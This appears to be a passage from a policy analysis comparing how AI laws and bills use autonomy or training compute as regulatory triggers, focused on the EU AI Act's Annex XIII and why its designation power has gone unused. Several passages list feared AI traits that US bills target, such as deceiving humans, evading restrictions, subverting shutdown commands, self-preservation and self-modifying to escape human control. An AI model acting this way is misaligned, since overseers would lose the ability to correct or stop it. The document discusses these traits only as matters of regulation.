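Autonomy was formally part of the trigger, since the definition helped to identify the companies that had to report, but in practice training compute determined who did. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting. Until then, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10^23. The largest version of the protein model ESM3 would have exceeded the biological threshold, but a highly autonomous agent trained with 10^25 operations would not have been covered.

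The Commerce Department proposed permanent reporting rules in September 2024 that kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, but it had not adopted them when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The order shows how easily a trigger based on behaviour can become one based on compute once officials need a test that companies can apply.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The strongest autonomy trigger is in a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. It would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill defines this as a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment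 of humanity.

The sponsors' definition changed during September. In an earlier one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system qualified if it could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, or could easily be modified to do so. That threshold is much lower than outperforming humans in most domains.

The ban would also cover less capable systems if they had a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The libertarian magazine Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill, explains that this means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, and deployment includes use inside a company. Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’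 ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) together identify five:

- automating AI research and development, or greatly speeding it up;
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers;
- helping with the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceiving humans;
- modifying its own functions.

The news site Common Dreams adds that the bill would prohibit programs able to subvert shutdown commands.

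Not all of these traits concern autonomy. A chatbot that only answers questions could help someone design a weapon or deceive a user. Automating AI research comes closest to what Annex XIII means by autonomy, because the model would have to plan experiments, write code, interpret results and decide what to try next over a long period. Even this trait does not always require autonomy, since a research assistant that needed constant direction could still greatly speed up its users' work. A system that modifies itself or prevents its own shutdown is autonomous in another sense, because it weakens people's control over it.

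The bill would still respond to autonomy more strongly than Annex XIII does. If a small model gained the ability to carry out AI research without help, it would become illegal at once, and no official would have to compare it with the leading models first. By contrast, a designated model can stay on the EU market if its provider meets the extra duties. If the bill's six traits are only examples, a court could decide that a high level of general autonomy also "could lead to" superintelligence.

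Such a trigger could cover many existing systems. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", which is close to the wording of a prohibited trait. Reason also cites a November 2026 assessment by METR, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Whether a doubling counts as "greatly" speeding up research is debatable. But Reason's reading that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current models is plausible, because the bill's alternative test, automating research, has no such qualifier.

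The vagueness is more serious than that of Annex XIII because of the bill's penalties, which apply to reckless as well as intentional violations. They could reach 20 years in prison in some cases, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). A developer would have to judge for itself whether its model could automate research, with what scaffolding and how reliably, and could be prosecuted if it judged recklessly. In the EU, the Commission has to answer these questions and inform the provider before the extra duties begin.

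The bill also contains a compute trigger. It would pause work on advanced AI, which the bill's summary defines as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had set clear rules. Companies that build or sell such systems would then need a charter from the department. Sanders and Casar use the same compute figure as the EU for their general regime and add the precursor traits for systems they want to prohibit.

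Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027. Casar has since proposed a shorter bill for the new Congress that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. Casar believes some Republicans might support it. Its trigger would probably respond to one kind of autonomy, but the existing bill does not define recursive self-improvement, so much would depend on how the drafters defined it.

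### Other bills

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, devotes much of its text to autonomy but does not make it the trigger. The bill would set up a testing programme in the US Department of Energy. Developers of advanced systems would have to take part and could not release a system unless they did.

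The programme would examine whether AI systems could approach superintelligence. It would also help Congress judge whether they might "exceed human oversight", according to the copy of the bill on congress.wiki. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists the relevant abilities as operating autonomously for long periods, matching or exceeding human cognition in most domains, and potentially self-modifying to escape human control. This description of autonomy is more useful than anything in Annex XIII because it mentions how long a system can work alone. But the bill as introduced applies to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the programme would not cover a system below that threshold, even if it could work autonomously for a month.

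The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, would work more like designation. The Department of Homeland Security could order leading AI companies to shut down or slow models that the government considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Officials could presumably consider a model's autonomy when judging the danger, as the Commission can under Annex XIII. However, they would issue the order in response to a particular threat, whereas designation imposes lasting duties on a model's provider.

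Another bill, the AI Research and Threat Assessment Act, would fund work on monitoring AI for self-preservation, self-replication and goals of its own, according to the Office of Rep. Sherman. This work would produce methods for measuring autonomy, but the bill would create no duties for developers whose models showed it. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that lawmakers in Britain have also proposed a ban on superintelligent AI.

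### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Trigger | Where autonomy appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | In force | Commission decision that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact | Trigger, as a factor in the decision |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million for most duties | Risk definition, incident reports and duties |
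| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted, in force from 1 January 2027 | Same figures as California | Risk definition, incident reports and duties |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026 | At least 10^26 operations, narrowed by the ministry's criteria | General definition of an AI system |
| China's Interim Measures on generative AI | In force since August 2023 | Public services, with extra duties for those that can shape opinion | Not in the trigger; non-binding guidance covers loss of control |
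| Kazakhstan's AI law | In force since January 2026 | Applies to AI systems generally | Classification, but other laws must set the rules for high autonomy |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models, under the interim rule | Definition of a dual-use model |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | US bill | Superintelligence or any one precursor trait; 10^25 operations for the pause | Trigger, through traits such as automating AI research |
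| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | US bill | More than 10^26 operations | Abilities that the testing programme assesses |

Of the enacted frontier laws in the table, only the EU's can bring a model into the regulated class because of greater autonomy while its compute stays below the threshold. At least one of the proposed laws has a stronger trigger of this kind.

Annex XIII is only part of what sets the EU apart, because autonomy could also count under Article 51(1)(a) of the AI Act. If the benchmarks for high-impact capabilities under that article included long agent tasks, a model's autonomy could help put it in the systemic-risk class without any designation. Annex XIII is unusual because it names autonomy and lets the Commission act on it when a model's overall capabilities are less clear.

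### Whether autonomy is really a trigger in Annex XIII

A sceptic could reply that Annex XIII contains no autonomy trigger, because no level of autonomy decides whether duties apply. The Commission must consider autonomy under point (e), but it can decline to designate a model, however autonomous. On this view, the trigger is the Commission's decision, and autonomy is only part of the evidence for it.

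It would be misleading to say that the EU regulates models "above a certain level of autonomy", because the Act sets no such level. It sets a threshold for training compute, 10^25 operations, but none for how many hours a model may work alone before the rules apply.

Despite this objection, Annex XIII still differs from SB 53. In California, proof that a small model could run a company for a year would not allow any official to bring the model under the statute. In the EU, the same proof could be the main reason for a lawful designation. The Commission would have to address it in any decision about the model, but because designation is discretionary, autonomy never determines the result by itself.

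The Commission's discretion also makes it workable to leave "autonomy" undefined. Under an automatic trigger, every developer has to know in advance which models are covered, and "level of autonomy" cannot settle that while test results depend so heavily on the tasks and scaffolding. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would leave developers to resolve that uncertainty under threat of prison. Under Annex XIII, the Commission can choose suitable tests for one model, explain them and defend them in court. The drawback is that a highly autonomous model stays outside the systemic-risk class until the Commission acts.

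## Why has the designation route been used so little?

No designation under Annex XIII was publicly known by early December 2026. The Commission has had the power to designate models since August 2025, and there are plausible candidates, such as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. Some of the likely reasons should disappear within a year or two, but others could keep the route unused for much longer.

### The public record

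A designation would be hard to keep secret, because Article 52 requires the Commission to list the model publicly. The Commission also announced its designation of ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act (DSA) on the day it made the decision.

The Commission does not appear to have published the list of systemic-risk models either. The Act sets no deadline for the first version. Its protection for trade secrets might justify leaving out an unreleased model, but not well-known models already on sale. The AI Office presumably has its own working list, because Mätzler reported that it asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions in its first information requests in August.

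No qualified alert from the scientific panel is publicly known. The European Commission did not mention one in its account of the panel's November meeting, though the panel could have issued one without announcing it. Notifications from providers are not public, so outsiders cannot tell which companies have accepted that their models are in the systemic-risk class.

### Four months with full powers

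The Commission appointed the panel in June 2026 and gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, so the whole procedure has been available for only four months. Amazon's designation under the DSA took about two months even without a dispute over user numbers, so a contested finding about a model's autonomy could easily take more than four. The Commission might therefore have nothing to announce yet even if it fully intended to designate a model.

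Timing is a weaker explanation for how little the route was used in the previous year, because the Commission could have designated a model without waiting for the panel. But it could not have fined a provider that ignored the designation, so designating a model early would have achieved little.

The panel is also still organising itself. In November, its members discussed the scope of their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The work on evaluations could include classifying smaller models, but the Commission did not list classification as a topic.

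### Models that are already in the class

Designation would add nothing for most leading models because they already exceed the compute threshold. No official public count of these models exists, but the research organisation Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models with estimated training compute of at least 10^25 operations. Its list stops in mid-2025. It found another 22 that were probably below the threshold but might exceed it.

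The number has almost certainly grown since. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028. Steady percentage growth from 33 in mid-2025 to that range would mean about 54 to 86 models at the end of 2026, though this estimate is rough because the two sources may count models differently. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed even 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80.

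The models below the threshold are harder to dismiss. When a developer does not disclose enough to calculate training compute, Epoch AI often estimates it from benchmark results. Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew. The method estimated that Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so the model performed like one above the threshold although it was below it. This error is smaller than the method's average error, a factor of 2.2, so it proves little by itself. But the method overestimated DeepSeek-V2's compute by a factor of 4.6, which suggests that DeepSeek was already getting unusually good results from its compute.

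Some efficient models belong to companies that already have systemic-risk duties. For example, Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are probably below the threshold. Designating one of them would require OpenAI to evaluate that model, but would not bring a new company under the rules. Designation would change most for a developer that has a very capable model but none above the threshold, and there are few such companies. Even DeepSeek may not be one, because its V4-Pro probably exceeds 10^25 operations.

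The overlap depends on where the threshold is set. Of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gave a numerical estimate, only two exceeded 10^26 operations. If the Commission raised the threshold to that figure to keep the class small, many models would drop out of the class, and the Commission might want to bring some of them back by designation.

### A small staff

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission gave slightly higher figures in June, when it told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

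The Commission had planned to have more staff by then. Its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, wrote in *Answer for question E-001868/25* (2025) that it aimed to have the equivalent of 202 full-time staff by the end of 2025. If that target covered the whole AI Office, the office was still about 30% short six months after the deadline. It later sought 53 more people, but partly to centralise other enforcement work and run a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test AI systems under supervision (MLex, *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*).

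Limited funding is part of the problem. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compared the office's €46.5 million in funding with the £100 million Britain's AI Security Institute started with. At least two of the office's staff moved to the institute in 2025.

The AI Office sent its first information requests to more than 30 providers, and its safety unit has about one staff member for each of them. The same staff must also read the replies, follow up on the summer's incidents and prepare evaluations. Designating a model would also require testing it and several leading models, writing a reasoned decision and probably defending that decision in court. A New York Times investigation found that staffing and budget limits had hampered enforcement of the Act in general (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

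Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to expand the team to 160 people by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) on the Czech site AI Founders. The site expects selective, complaint-driven enforcement until the team grows. Designation would still be possible, since one good complaint about a small model could start an inquiry. The AI Office has set up tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and a reporting channel for companies that build on other providers' models. But with so few staff, the office has good reason to start with the companies whose models carry the greatest known risks, and most of those models are already classified as posing systemic risk.

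### No official test of equivalence

The Commission has not adopted a scoring rule for deciding when a smaller model is equivalent to the most advanced ones. The Joint Research Centre's six outside studies informed the 2025 guidelines (European Commission, 2025), but those guidelines contain no exhaustive list or method for determining systemic risk, according to the law firm Paul Weiss.

The AI Office is developing evaluation methods, but mainly for models already classified as posing systemic risk. In January 2027 it will hold a workshop on "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks who should qualify as an evaluator, what they should see and what they may publish. The answers will help the office assess OpenAI's or Google's largest models,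 but they will not settle how closely a smaller model must match them before the Commission can designate it.

Without a method, the first decision is slower and riskier, but it is still possible because the Commission could explain its tests in the decision itself.

### Other ways to get similar results

The Commission can sometimes get what it wants without a designation. An information request takes much less work and may persuade a provider to notify a model itself. According to Mätzler, who represents model providers, the AI Office now expects providers to have checked the systemic-risk criteria. Companies can also follow the safety chapter of the Code of Practice or publish their own risk policies, as DeepSeek did in December.

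These alternatives have limits. A company can drop a voluntary policy when it becomes expensive, and the Commission cannot fine it for doing so. An information request produces documents but does not oblige a provider to evaluate its model or reduce risks.

The DSA removes part of the reason to designate widely used models. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, sees it as the main law for risks from ChatGPT's design and use. But she points out that it neither regulates how companies train models nor directly binds the developers. It therefore doesn't substitute for designating models based on their autonomy.

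### Political pressure in both directions

Fears about Europe's competitiveness have slowed the Act's implementation. The New York Times reported in September, in the investigation summarised by Uuk, that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to strengthen regulation and feared the economic and geopolitical consequences if other countries did not follow. The US government opposes international AI regulation, and President Trump has called existential risk from AI a "hoax".

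Europe also depends on American models. IAPP reported that in June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its Mythos and Fable models, but lifted the restrictions after the company worked to address the government's concerns. European officials could fear that a dispute over regulation would put access at risk again, although there is no public evidence that such fears have influenced a designation decision.

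Other politicians want the Commission to do more. In May, members of the European Parliament called for urgent action on the cybersecurity risks of models such as Mythos (Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*). Axel Voss, a German member and ally of von der Leyen, later complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. In September, von der Leyen herself argued for slowing the pace of frontier AI (Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). In November, according to Uuk, three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders to enforce the rules fully, with fines and market withdrawals if necessary.

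American pressure is a particularly weak explanation for the lack of designations. The Commission designated ChatGPT under the DSA and sent formal questions to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the same month. The best-known candidate under Annex XIII is Chinese, so designating it would impose no new duties on an American company. Concern about competitiveness could matter more for a European candidate, but the compute threshold had probably already covered Mistral, Europe's leading developer. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large and Mistral Large 2 were both trained with more than 10^25 operations.

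### The risk of losing in court

A designation is riskier to defend than a classification based on compute. Disputes over compute are mostly about arithmetic and records, but a provider challenging a designation can also contest the choice of tests and what the undefined terms in Annex XIII mean.

The Commission could reduce this risk by writing a precise test, such as a scoring rule, into a delegated act, but a provider could then challenge that act. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code (2025)* cites settled EU case law under which only the legislature can adopt the essential rules of a law. The provider could argue that a scoring rule is essential because it decides who faces the Act's strictest duties for models. The Commission would reply that Article 52(4) expressly allows it to specify the criteria. Its position seems stronger if the rule only explains the existing criteria.

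There is no public evidence that fear of litigation has stopped the Commission from designating models. It has defended designations under the Digital Services Act in court and won. But the uncertainty about Annex XIII will last until the Commission designates a model and a court rules on that designation.

### The explanations ranked

The table ranks the explanations by how well the public evidence supports them.

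| Explanation | Support | Will it fade? |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Strong, especially since August 2026 | Yes, probably during 2027 |
| Leading models already in the class | Strong for those models, weak for efficient smaller ones | No, unless the Commission raises the threshold |
| Staffing | Fairly strong, but no direct link to a particular decision | Only if the AI Office hires |
| No official method | Moderate, because one decision could explain its own tests | Only if the Commission adopts one |
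| Substitutes | Moderate for reach, weak for autonomy | No |
| Politics | Mixed, with pressure in both directions | Unpredictable |
| Legal risk | Plausible, but without direct evidence | Only after a court ruling |

The first two explanations are enough to account for the record so far. If the AI Office still had not examined any strong agent trained below the threshold by the end of 2027, those explanations would no longer be enough, and the lack of staff and of an official method would be the more likely causes.

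### The case for restraint

Leaving the power unused may also be good policy. A company planning a training run can calculate its compute in advance, but it cannot know whether the Commission will later find its model autonomous enough to designate. If the Commission often designated models below 10^25 operations, developers could no longer rely on that figure when planning, and the uncertainty would be hardest on small companies.

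The Commission may also reasonably prefer to wait for a model that is clearly close to the leading models before making its first designation. A designation based on poor tests could fail in court and make later, better-founded decisions harder to defend.

The power to designate models can influence companies even if the Commission never uses it. A developer whose small model performs unusually well might test it more thoroughly or sign the Code of Practice, hoping that the Commission will see less need to designate it. However, no provider is publicly known to have done this because of Annex XIII. The incentive is also limited, because the Commission does not accept safety measures as a reason to keep a model out of the systemic-risk class. Such steps could help a provider only by persuading the Commission not to use its discretion.

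Companies will also take a reserve power seriously only if they believe the Commission can recognise a model that warrants designation and would designate it. The lack of a published standard and the small staff make both harder to believe. The Commission could make its restraint more convincing by reviewing the obvious candidates and explaining in general terms why it had not designated them. It is not publicly known to have done so.

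### Ways to make the route usable

The most obvious reform is for the Commission to publish its method, stating which tests it will run, which scaffolding it will use and how close a model must come to the leading models. Providers could then check their own models, and courts would have a standard for judging the Commission's decisions.

The main objection is that any precise rule would be somewhat arbitrary and would soon be out of date. For example, suppose a model counts as "equivalent" if it reaches 90% of the better of the results from Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to DeepSeek's published results, V4.1-Flash does this on four of the six tests that DeepSeek's comparison shares with the earlier table, so it would qualify if the rule required a majority. It would not qualify if the rule used the average, because its results average only about 86% of the better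 rival's. The Commission could publish its general approach and explain the exact margin in each decision, but providers would then have less certainty.

Safe harbours are another way to give providers certainty. The Commission could announce that it will not normally designate a model trained with fewer than 10^24 operations. Most small developers could stop worrying about Annex XIII, while V4.1-Flash, at about 4.3 × 10^24, would remain a possible candidate. But this floor would become outdated in the same way as the existing threshold. Alternatively, the Commission could promise not to designate a model for a year if its provider tests it and shares the results. But if customers discovered a dangerous ability in the second month, the Commission would have to either break its promise or wait until the year ended to designate the model.

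Regular capability reviews would make designation depend less on chance complaints. Twice a year, the AI Office could test the strongest models below the threshold alongside a few leading ones, but this would take a lot of staff time. If each of Epoch AI's 22 borderline models took two people three weeks to test, one round would need 132 person-weeks, or about three people for a year. Two rounds would occupy six people, a sixth of a 36-person unit, not counting the work of drafting decisions. Testing only five or six candidates would be more realistic.

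The reviews would work better if the AI Office could check what providers tell it. Uuk reports that the signatories of the November open letter want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. Such checks might show that some apparent candidates for designation had exceeded the compute threshold all along. The checks would require technical staff, whom the office has struggled to hire.

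The most far-reaching option is to base the duties on the developer instead of the model. California already reserves most of its duties for developers with high revenue. Huxiu also points to Illinois legislation that lists developing a model as a trigger, and suggests that lawmakers may recognise "quasi-providers", companies with duties during training and testing. A similar rule in the EU could cover a company's small agents and unreleased models without a separate decision on each one. However, lawmakers would have to amend the Act, because its duties apply to models that a provider has placed on the market. A company's size is also a poor measure of what its models can do, so a revenue threshold would place duties on a large company's harmless models and miss a start-up whose only model was a highly capable agent.
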